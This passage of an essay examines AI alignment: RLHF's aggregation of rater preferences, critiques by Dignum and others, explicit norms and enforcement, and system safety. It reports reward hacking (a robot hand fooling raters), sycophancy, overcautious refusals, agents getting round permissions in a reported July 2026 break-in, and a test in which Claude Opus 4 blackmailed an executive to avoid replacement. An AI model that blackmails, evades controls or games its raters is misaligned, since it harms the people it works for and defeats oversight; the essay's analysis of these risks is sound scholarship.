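| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | Once in about 3,300 |
| 0.0325 | About 260,000 to 1 | Almost never |

The last two values are realistic, since *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using both. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the odds are not exact, but the direction is clear. The reward still contains the 60–40 margin, but the training step then turns that modest majority into near unanimity.

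Other information is lost earlier, when the votes become one number. The reward model doesn't record who the 40 were, why they disagreed or how much it mattered to them. The gap would be 0.41 whether all 100 raters hardly cared and chose almost at random, or the 40 had a medical condition that made answer a dangerous for them. OpenAI usually paid only one contractor to judge each comparison, so its researchers often couldn't tell whether raters would disagree about a particular pair.

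Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this kind of pooling ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. They give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on going to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If four-fifths of users each lost one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the rest each gained 50, including it would bring an average gain of more than nine units, but the raters would vote four to one against it. The paper also shows that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

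Engineers can avoid some of this loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, not just one, to distinguish contested answers from those that everybody finds mediocre. They tried it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected where the two aims conflicted, and by marking contested answers down, they made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. People still have to decide what to do about the disagreements it detects.

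### The critique from Umeå and Delft

Seven researchers, including Roel Dobbe, have made the fullest case against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Four of them are at Umeå and two at Delft. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) called RLHF "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), softened "woefully" to "deeply" and added that RLHF may do harm if people treat it as a complete solution. Both versions accept that RLHF has made language models perform better.

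Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object first that the aims are vague. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because these words are "simple and memorable". When the company collected ratings, it mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. Raters then reward what they happen to notice. The critics cite an experiment in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

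They also complain that raters choose the less harmful of two answers, which they think implies a tolerance for harm. This is a weak point, since a rater can rank a polite refusal above a recipe for napalm without tolerating any harm. Their stronger objection is that raters judge answers in isolation, while much of the harm depends on who uses an answer and for what. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem when they asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the output.

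The three aims also conflict. A model that avoids every risk of harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. It may also refuse to tell a story about a trans person, and that refusal can itself be insulting. Helpfulness and honesty conflict in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that matches their own views to a correct one, and a reward model fitted to their choices will reward agreement. In one study that the paper cites, models became much worse at simple arithmetic after the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

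Critics also question whose preferences count. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that recruiting raters from more countries wouldn't be enough, because people in insecure jobs have reason to give the ratings they think their mostly American employers want. Values also change, but training preserves what the raters thought at the time. A company that sells the same model around the world may then spread those views, and the way of writing that goes with them, to people who had no say.

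The paper's last objection is that developers who rely on RLHF are looking for safety in the wrong place. It draws on the "curse of flexibility" described by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A physical machine limits what its designers can attempt, but software can do almost anything, so its makers easily lose track of what it should and shouldn't do. General-purpose language models are an extreme case. The paper recommends smaller models with limited purposes, safety requirements that the people affected have helped to negotiate, and tests of both a system's outputs and what happens when people use it.

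This is good advice for a benefits office or a hospital, which can describe the job it wants done. It helps less with systems that people buy because they can do many jobs. As long as companies sell these, someone has to decide how they behave by default. The paper also doesn't show that a general-purpose model would be safer without RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues had already reached its main conclusion, that the technique can't make AI safe by itself. They wrote that alignment techniques "are not a panacea" and listed medical diagnosis, credit and law enforcement among the areas where language models should be used with great care or not at all.

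### Fairness as a political decision

Dignum applies a broader version of the objection to all AI systems. In her summary of *The AI Paradox*, she writes that they all reflect choices about what to measure, optimise and ignore. She adds that "justice is not a statistical property" and that a system with less measurable bias can still produce unjust results if its makers ignore history and social context. To her, deciding what is fair is a moral and political responsibility.

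The 60-to-40 vote illustrates her point. If the raters are choosing the tone of a birthday greeting, the majority may as well win. If the 40 need to know about a grant that would pay for their education, it's far from obvious that the majority should win. Adding raters would measure the split more precisely, but it wouldn't settle whether a case is more like the greeting or the grant.

Dignum's claim is no reason to measure less, though. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found by counting that the tax authorities had checked parents of foreign descent more often. Similarly, *Aligning to What?* reports tests of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, for bias against African Americans after several forms of preference training. In most cases the bias stayed about the same or got worse. That result may not hold for larger or newer models, but without such tests nobody could contradict a company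 that advertised "alignment with human values".

### Fair procedures for choosing values

Alignment researchers had raised many of these problems themselves. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues named their contractors, themselves and OpenAI's customers. They wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority most. A year later, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the technique's faults and separated those that better RLHF might fix from those that need a different method. The technical part of the Umeå critique relies on this catalogue.

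The most thorough answer on values came before InstructGPT, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, making a system reliably follow some set of values, and a normative part, choosing those values. He considers six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, observed preferences, better-informed preferences, interests or values. He finds observed preferences a poor guide because people want things that harm them, and some want to restrict or hurt others. People who have had little all their lives may also have learned to want little, so a system that gives them what they want would prolong the injustice.

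Gabriel argues that even if somebody found the correct moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, rather than replacing preferences with such a theory, and examines three options.

- **Overlapping consensus.** People with different moral and religious beliefs may support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give a machine little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support.
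- **The veil of ignorance.** The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.
- **Social choice.** A society could combine individual views by a formal rule, or by voting and discussion. But the economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet even a few mild conditions of reasonableness.

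None of these procedures produces a finished list of principles, and each needs an institution to carry it out. Gabriel and Dignum therefore agree more than the quarrel suggests. Gabriel writes that there are limits to "what can be done by technologists alone" and that nobody can work out what a machine ought to do just by studying what people already choose.

The critics have a better case against the field as a whole. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on the subject. They found that 79 percent didn't define values, 82 percent used preferences in their place, and 91 percent didn't name the group of people whose values the system should follow. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The reviewers started from four papers on preference training and assistants and then collected work that cited them, which favored papers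 about preferences. On several questions, such as whether a paper treats values as fixed, two readers agreed only about half the time. But they agreed at least about 80 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences and whether it specified whose values it meant, and even a generous correction would leave a large majority of papers that didn't specify whose values they meant.

### Alignment of institutions

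Researchers have recently tried to make institutions part of alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. By that definition, no company could finish aligning a model before releasing it.

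Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Their co-authors include Gabriel and Ryan Lowe, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project. They argue that a system can do exactly what its operator intends and still do damage if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. For example, a person joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software records this as engagement, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. None of these measures captures why she joined, and the company may earn most by keeping her scrolling. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions together by replacing lists of preferences with "thick" models of value, which record why people care about something and can distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or a fad.

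With this plan, Edelman and colleagues concede most of what Dignum's school says about context. However, they admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The plan also gives no obvious reason why a company that profits from compulsive scrolling would adopt a model of value under which it should stop. Somebody would probably need the power to make it do so, which is Dignum's point about governance.

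In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies a model from economics to AI. In the model, a principal, such as a house seller, delegates work to an agent, such as an estate agent, who may have different goals or know things the seller doesn't. LaCroix argues that AI systems can fail the people who rely on them in three ways. The objective may be wrong, people may be unable to see or check what the system does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Software that predicts crime from old arrest records can fail in all three ways. Arrests are a biased measure of crime, residents can't inspect the program, and it serves the police rather than the neighbourhoods they patrol.

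LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs. The argument supports a more modest conclusion, because LaCroix also says that reducing one of the three failures doesn't guarantee reducing the others. A city could give residents full control of the crime software and still find that it measures the wrong thing, or that nobody can tell what it is doing. Regulators could require the city to fix these problems, but engineers would still have to know how.

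### Written principles

Companies no longer rely only on RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is simpler and takes less compute, but it optimises the same objective, so it would treat the 60 and the 40 as RLHF does.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a bigger change. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and engineers train it on the results. OpenAI has published a comparable document, its Model Spec. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that Constitutional AI needs less human labelling but makes a model's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles.

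Written principles partly answer the complaint about vague aims. Outsiders can read a published principle and argue with it, which they couldn't do with the private judgments of 40 contractors. A document can also specify which aim comes first when two conflict. But Edelman and colleagues object that general phrases fail in situations their writers didn't imagine, so companies have to keep patching them. Their example is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Training a model on a principle also only makes the model more likely to follow it, whereas a separate program can enforce an explicit norm.

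Written principles may give people outside the company even less say over whose values count. With RLHF, at least some of them influenced the result. When the company writes the principles and a model applies them, nobody outside needs to take part, a trend Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues dismiss a model's criticism of its own answers because they think language models can't reason. That view is no longer tenable, but their political objection doesn't depend on it, because the company still chooses the principles however well the model reasons from them.

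A better document also gives little information about what happens when people use the system. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues welcome one recent technique that addresses this, in which raters see the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. Buyers can also mistake a company's claim of alignment for a test result. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives based on the company's claim that Constitutional AI had aligned them with human values, a claim that no independent body had evaluated.

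### Whose values, and whether training can instil them

The critique often conflates whose values a system should serve with whether training can make a system reliably serve any values once someone has chosen them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues are persuasive on the first question, and conclude that people who see alignment as mostly technical misunderstand it. But much of the second question is technical, and their main answer to it is to build smaller systems.

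As training makes models better at following instructions, it matters more whose values guide them. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. Perfect obedience would not have prevented harm in the Dutch case either, since the risk model would have done what the tax authorities asked.

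Even if a citizens' assembly settled that question by drawing up principles through a procedure that everyone accepted, and all 100 raters applied them in the same way, training could still go wrong. It has done so in cases where nobody disagreed about the aim. BlueDot Impact describes an experiment in which OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and the raters approved because it seemed to be holding the ball. Gabriel gives an example without human raters, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

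These failures were harmless and easy to spot, but similar ones are harder to spot when a system does work that its raters can't fully check, such as a long computer program or an argument in a field they don't know. The raters can only reward what looks right to them, even if they all have excellent values. The penalty for drifting doesn't solve this, because it only keeps the model close to what it was before.

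The two questions affect each other. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first build a neutral method of alignment and load any values into it later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits moral theories that do the same, but it may be harder to use for rights that no total can override. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no RLHF system can closely represent diverse values, remain practical to compute and withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions at the same time. If that is right, a fairer answer to the first question could make the second harder to answer.

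For the most extreme risks, though, disagreement about values matters much less. Smart and colleagues criticise a 2023 paper for assuming that a superhuman model could be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving "hard philosophical questions of human values". That assumption would be inadequate if the goal were fairness, but it is reasonable when the goal is to prevent extinction, because people who disagree about student grants, slurs and free speech nearly all agree that a machine shouldn't kill them. The difficulty is training a system to respect that wish reliably. The main exception is a system that faithfully serves someone who wants to seize power, because the training has then worked and the danger comes entirely from whose values the system serves.

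## Explicit norms and institutions as an alternative to alignment

Researchers on multi-agent systems, the field Virginia Dignum comes from, have long wanted to govern software through explicit norms and institutions. They write norms for an agent and build institutions, which are shared settings with roles, rules and someone to enforce them, instead of training the agent to have good values. Speed limits work similarly. Some drivers slow down outside a school because they care about children and others because they can't afford the fine, but a town only needs to know how fast they drove to enforce the limit.

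### Norms for software agents

A norm is an explicit rule stating what an agent must, may or must not do, when it applies, and what happens if the agent breaks it. In her September 2026 essay on Thinking in Public, Dignum traces research on such norms to 1996, when her husband, Frank Dignum, started a series of workshops on autonomous agents and norms. *Autonomous agents with norms* (Frank Dignum, 1999) sorts norms into three levels. Conventions bind a whole society, as traffic law does. Contracts bind the agents that make them, for example to deliver a parcel by three o'clock. At the private level, an agent turns these obligations into its own decisions. The paper models norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and uses speech act theory to model how a promise or an order can create a new obligation.

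Dignum also points to the workshops on coordination, organisations, institutions and norms (COIN). According to COIN's own history, the first was held in Hakodate, Japan, in 2006. The organisers added ethics to the name in 2020, making it COINE, and *International Workshop on Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms and Ethics* (2026) reports 17 published volumes of proceedings. The field is therefore well established, even if few people outside it have read the results.

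The survey volume *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), whose opening chapter Frank Dignum co-wrote, groups norms with money and ownership as things that exist only because people agree on them. A norm therefore doesn't physically stop anyone, so a designer has to decide what happens when an agent ignores it.

### A speed limit outside a school

Virginia Dignum's own example is a car. Engineers can build one that reaches 300 km/h, she writes, and people can also define and enforce a rule that it can't go faster than 30 km/h in front of a school. She doesn't write the rule out for a machine, but her husband and two colleagues at Utrecht published a format for doing so in 2004. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Frank Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, illustrate it with organ donation, where a program must not assign an organ to a patient before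 checking that the two are compatible. In their notation, the core of the speed limit would look roughly like this:

FORBIDDEN(car, speed(car) > 30) IF in(car, school zone)

A complete norm also covers what happens after a breach.

| Part of the norm | Outside the school |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any car, whoever or whatever is driving |
| What it forbids | Driving faster than 30 km/h |
| Under which condition | The car is in the school zone |
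| Until when | The car leaves the zone |
| What counts as a breach | Being in the zone and above 30 km/h at the same time |
| Detection | A roadside camera measures the speed |
| Sanction | The town fines the car's owner €200 |
| Repair | The car slows down, and the town records the incident |

Suppose a self-driving van has to deliver a parcel by three o'clock. Its designers used the classic belief–desire–intention model. The van's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its possible goals, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to.

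1. The van reads the road sign and adds to its beliefs that it is in a school zone and that the limit applies.
2. It weighs the limit against its goal. The zone is 500 metres long, so crossing it takes 60 seconds at 30 km/h and 36 seconds at 50. Those 24 seconds would get the parcel there on time, which is worth €20 to the owner. With a fine of €200, speeding pays if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent, and the van puts it at 5 percent.
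3. It forms the intention to speed and crosses the zone at 50.
4. The camera is working and records the breach.
5. The town fines the owner. The van raises its estimate of getting caught to 50 percent, and the next day it passes the school at 30.

A van can obey a speed limit of 30 without caring about the children the limit protects. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues assume that an institution can neither see nor control what goes on inside the agents that join it, so they don't try to prevent agents from having forbidden aims. Explicit norms also avoid much of the trouble with learned preferences. A town council can debate the speed limit in public and change it later, and nobody has to infer it from the choices of hired raters.

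### Preventing a breach and punishing one

Dignum writes that the car "can not go faster", which describes a speed limiter better than a fine. Researchers call it regimentation when a system makes breaking a rule impossible, and enforcement when an agent can break the rule but somebody detects and punishes the violation. A limiter linked to the van's map would regiment the speed limit, so the van could not choose to speed. Neither method requires the van to have human values. The limiter works whatever the van's goals are, and the fine works as long as the van counts the owner's money as a cost.

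In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre compare regimentation, which makes breaking a rule impossible, with enforcement, which penalizes it. People generally expect regimentation to make a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. It also isn't always available, since a library can't make it impossible to return a book late. Enforcement depends on setting the right penalty, because a low one deters nobody and a very high one may leave the agent with nothing to lose by breaking the rule again. They also describe a compromise, in which the system allows an action and reverses it if it turns out to break a rule. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour on this principle, but the approach doesn't work for harms that can't be reversed, such as a collision or a leaked file.

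Frank Dignum has long had doubts about regimentation. He, Aldewereld and colleagues objected that hard constraints severely limit agents' autonomy. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) go further and argue that treating norms as constraints misses their point, because a norm matters most when somebody decides to violate it. They give the example of a driver whom nobody would blame for speeding to hospital with a partner in labour.

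A speed limiter would hold a car at 30 even on the way to a birth. Enforcement would let the car speed, and a court could waive the fine afterwards. But an agent that decides for itself when to break the limit has to recognise that a birth justifies speeding and a parcel delivery doesn't. The Dignums trace that difference to values that a society shares and mostly leaves implicit. Explicit norms therefore avoid the problem of getting human values into a machine only if nobody expects the machine to judge exceptions.

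Programmers can write some exceptions into the rules. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues cite Dutch law on police registers, where one paragraph requires the system to log automated retrievals and another lifts that duty when the data come from a link between registers that already has its own report. The researchers knew of no efficient way for software to reason about such conflicts while running, so they recommended resolving them beforehand. This is manageable for a police register, but nobody could list all the exceptions a general-purpose assistant would need.

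### King Midas and the thirty-years claim

Dignum's September essay goes further than calling norms useful, and describes the paperclip maximiser as "a design failure that has been understood, and addressed". She says the agents community has been addressing it for thirty years. Nick Bostrom imagined this machine, which pursues the goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else. Dignum attributes this outcome to giving a system a goal without constraints on how to reach it.

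She illustrates the failure with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, set no limits, and lost his food, his wife and his children. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of alignment research, has used the same story for years. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes him as saying that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He also explains the failure mathematically. If an outcome depends on n variables but the objective includes only k of them, a system that optimises the objective will often push the other n − k to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. If the van's only objective were to minimise delivery time, it would pass the school at top speed.

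Russell and Dignum also agree that this can happen without a machine developing a will. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that the harmful objectives will be ones "we ourselves have inserted", and that nobody needs to assume an emergent consciousness. When Dignum tells journalists that AI has no will or intentions, she isn't answering Russell's argument, which depends on neither.

Dignum and Russell differ over the remedy. Dignum would have told Midas to word his wish more carefully. Russell would have wanted the god to ask whether Midas meant his food as well, because he thinks people can seldom state their objectives completely outside artificial settings such as a Go board. A speed limit controls only the van's speed, and the van could still block an ambulance at 29 km/h. Someone can write a rule against that too, but each new rule covers only what its writers thought of, and it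 may produce the wrong behavior. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* (2020) reports that the researcher Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. The cars were correctly following a rule about avoiding moving objects.

Russell made his own proposal in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates it. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no reason to resist being switched off, since a person's attempt to do so is evidence that it was about to do something people don't want. But this proposal also faces the problems with preferences. Russell lists as open questions how to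 combine the preferences of different people and how to learn from people who make mistakes. For example, a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed every move was rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Dignum is right that her field understood the failure long ago, but whether it also "addressed" the failure depends on the kind of agent involved.

### Written goals and learned dispositions

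Programmers wrote down the goals and rules of classical agents and could read them back. The Dignums give the example of an agent that books flights. It searches within a set corridor and gives up when it has tried every route there, so it will never send a traveller from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. Engineers can also use logic to check whether such an agent's actions fit its goals. But people have to supply all its knowledge by hand, so it may be unable to handle a situation they didn't prepare it for.

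An agent built on a language model nearly always finds an action to take. But its behaviour comes from dispositions it acquired through RLHF and other training methods, and no rule sets them directly. Its owner can add "never exceed 30 km/h" to its instructions, and it will probably comply, but the instruction is only one more input to the model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the same change, from norms that engineers could verify mathematically to norms embedded in a model's statistics. It presents Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a blend of the two.

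The Dignums' own paper is good evidence against the stronger reading of the thirty-years claim. They describe a language-model agent that books a traveller's flight home for the last morning of a conference because the ticket is on sale. They write that careful instructions would prevent this, but that a user who forgets something will still get bad, unforeseen results, as with traditional agents. This is very close to Russell's argument. Ten months before the September essay, they also wrote that language-model agents don't model norms, and that researchers in their field had "failed to communicate and leverage their own work". Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, similarly complains that talk of "agentic AI" overlooks decades of research.

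A more defensible version of the claim is that the field dealt with the failure in agents that people programmed, and companies then built a different kind of agent. Dignum could reply that the companies didn't have to. She said on the Carnegie Council podcast that AI based on rules, plans and relations is more transparent and easier to regulate than data-driven AI. This is a reasonable argument for choosing different technology, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to make a language-model agent safe now.

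For that engineer, the Dignums suggest starting with a traditional agent and using a language model for specific parts. The agent holds the goal and checks the result, while the model works out the practical details. If the agent can't find an appropriate action, it asks the user. The Dignums consider this better than taking a wrong action that other agents then build on. Their approach should work well for booking a flight, because a simple program can check the dates and the price. It is less promising for building a large piece of software, where checking the result may take as much skill as producing it. Some of their objections to language models are out of date, such as the remark that the models are notoriously weak at argument. Their main objection still applies, because even a very capable model comes with no guarantee that it will act tomorrow as it did today.

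### Where rules from outside still work

Much of the older research still applies to language models, because it never relied on knowing what went on inside an agent. In the electronic institutions of the early 2000s, such as an auction house called the Fishmarket, agents couldn't deal with each other directly. Each had a "governor", a program that passed on permitted messages and blocked the rest. Permissions restrict today's agents in a similar way. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, even if its training went badly, and an owner who is liable for its purchases has a reason to cap them. Engineers have begun to build such controls for language models. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) cites AgentSpec, which enforces rules while an agent is running, and a 2026 paper on governing agents through deontic policies.

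But the Fishmarket's designers could list everything an agent was allowed to say. No one can list every possible action of an agent that writes code and sends emails, and a governor would have to understand an email to know whether it was misleading. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sorted norms by how hard it is to detect a breach, and the same sorting helps with language models.

| How a breach comes to light | Case from 2004 | A similar case today |
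|---|---|---|
| A program can check at any time | Only users with full control of a register may appoint others | An agent may not spend more than €500 |
| A program can check if engineers add records or alarms | A buyer must bid before leaving the auction | An agent may open only the files its task requires |
| Constant checking costs too much, so inspectors take samples | Random checks, as at airports | An agent may not add insecure code to a large program |
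| Only people with other information can judge | Administrators must correct wrong data in a register | An agent may not mislead a customer |
| Nobody can observe the breach directly | Auctioneers may not exchange secret messages | An agent may not plan to evade its overseers |

The speed limit is an easy case because a camera can measure speed and 30 km/h needs no interpretation. The rules that matter most for a very capable agent tend to be near the bottom of the table. For those rules, people rely on overseers to notice a breach, or on the agent to understand the rule correctly and be disposed to follow it. Alignment research aims to produce that disposition.

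Sanctions also work differently for language models. The van responded to the fine because its designers had built the cost into its decisions. A language model has no money to lose, so the fine has to fall on its owner, whom Dignum wants to hold responsible. But the owner then has to change how the agent behaves. Tighter permissions may be enough. If they would make the agent useless, the owner has to use a better-trained model or withdraw the agent.

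The 2004 paper also describes a limit that Dignum's essay leaves out. A system can prevent unwanted behaviour only if it has full control over the agent, and otherwise its designers have to plan for violations. Permissions provide control only if agents can't get around them, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs in July 2026. Planning for violations works when someone can repair the damage. The norms researchers' own reasoning therefore implies that preventing an irreparable catastrophe requires full control, which alignment researchers doubt anyone would have over a superintelligent agent.

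### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe thinks that safety depends on how the technology, the people and the institutions around them work together, and that it is a mistake to look for it in any single component, whether a model or a rule. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starting with her principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a town that wants to protect its schoolchildren would add a speed bump, a fence and a crossing guard to the speed limit, so that one speeding van is less likely to kill anyone.

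Dobbe's example is a May 2016 crash in Florida that killed Joshua Brown. He was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when it hit a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown had detected the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that the software wasn't designed to recognise a crossing lorry and that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. So Tesla had a norm for its drivers but built a car that made it easy to ignore. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either make the software detect such lorries or restrict it to situations where its errors can't be dangerous.

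Looking at the whole system also helps when no single component is at fault. In her September essay, Dignum says the realistic danger is a legitimate task that runs out of control, and mentions the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading sent share prices plunging. Every program in such a market may be doing what its owner wants. An exchange can protect itself by halting trading when prices move too fast, without knowing the programs' goals.

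Dobbe also takes from Leveson's work four conditions for controlling a hazardous process. The controller needs goals that include safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The Dutch tax authorities acted on families' incomes, but their system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that if the system's designers had included those effects in their model, they could have ruled out condemning people without due process.

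The owner of a language-model agent can set constraints, withdraw its access and read its logs. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because Dobbe says that human controllers also need a model of how the AI itself behaves, and nobody has a very good one for these systems. Much alignment research aims to produce such a model, so it has a role in system safety, although on this view it is not enough.

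Dobbe objects that AI safety research concentrates on the model's objective and other internal parts. He warns that relying on the model alone to contain the safety constraints is dangerous, since people should expect models to fail. This is a good argument against a company that treats a well-trained model as proof of a safe product. Smart and colleagues use his work to argue that AI accidents result from basic design choices rather than unanticipated emergent behaviour. But the two explanations are compatible, because a design choice can have effects that the designer didn't anticipate.

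Both sides now use Leveson's ideas. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt her method of hazard analysis to AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, want developers to be able to trace safety requirements and who is responsible for them, and to treat how an organisation works as an engineering concern. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post about the risk of losing control of AI, mentions that the UK AI Security Institute used an example from this tradition as a starting point for some of its risk modelling.

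Most of the accidents behind these methods involved components that broke, or people who misunderstood them. Tesla's software failed to detect the lorry, but it did not try to bypass the brakes. A fence, a speed bump and a crossing guard protect well against a careless driver, because all three are unlikely to fail at once, but less well against a driver who studies them for weak points. The value of such safeguards for AI therefore depends partly on whether an agent would ever look for their weak points.

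## Whether AI systems can act against the people who run them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents looked for weak points and found several. Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Virginia Dignum argued in a September essay on Thinking in Public that "agents do not escape". She objected to headlines about AI "taking control" because they suggest "a will that does not exist". Her argument has four parts.

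1. AI systems have no consciousness, will or intentions, and current designs contain no mechanism for them.
2. An agent follows the goal that people gave it. If they set no limits on how to reach the goal, it follows the goal blindly.
3. An agent can hack or acquire resources only with access that people have granted.
4. Reports of models that scheme or resist shutdown come from artificial tests that prompt the behaviour. What researchers observe is "a pattern in text, not a decision".

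She concludes that no AI system has the goals of its own, or the independent means, that it would need to enslave anybody.

The second part is a large concession, because an agent that blindly follows a goal past its owner's unstated limits is misaligned. Dignum had been stricter in February 2026, when she criticised an interview that the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave at Davos. She wrote in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* that AI systems "do not have intentions, goals, or agency". The two statements are compatible only if "goal" has two meanings. A goal can be something one cares about or a result that a system's behaviour keeps working towards. Dignum denies that machines have goals of the first kind, but the case for worrying about machines requires only goals of the second kind.

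### Sociotechnical blindness

Nine years earlier, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had worked out the theory behind this complaint in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), which describes two faults in the way people talk about AI. The first is confusion over "autonomy". AI researchers use the word as a metaphor for several kinds of computation, and can call a vacuum cleaner autonomous if it finds its own way round a room, but newspaper readers think of human autonomy and imagine a machine out of human control. The second is "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the essential part people play at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. A headline such as "Algorithm cuts off family's benefits" has this fault because it leaves out the minister, the managers and the official who pressed the button.

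Johnson and Verdicchio worried that frightening talk might hold back AI research. Dignum makes the same observation but worries that companies will escape blame.

This is sound advice about language, but a theory about what descriptions leave out can't be used to predict what a machine will do. Descriptions can also leave out what the machine did. An account of the July break-in that named every manager but never mentioned the agents' actions would be useless to the engineers who had to prevent another one.

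### Goals without a will

The wider argument for worry requires a system whose behaviour reliably works towards a result nobody intended, and keeps doing so when people try to correct it. Like Stuart Russell's warning about badly chosen objectives, it doesn't depend on the system having a will. A chess program doesn't want to win in any sense that Dignum would accept, but its opponent should still expect it to defend its queen, and will lose by assuming that a statistical system won't.

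Dignum's distinction between a pattern in text and a decision matters for a chatbot, whose threats may only imitate a film script. It matters much less for an agent, because some of the text an agent produces is commands that a computer carries out. If one of those commands deletes a file, the file is gone whether or not the command resulted from a decision.

It is harder to show that people cannot correct an AI system than to show that it behaves badly. Plenty of software does things its makers never intended, and they fix it or switch it off. The evidence therefore has to show that the bad behaviour arises without someone asking for it, and that ordinary attempts to stop it fail.

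### Experiments on scheming and shutdown

Researchers say a system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues a misaligned goal. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by giving them access to the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs.

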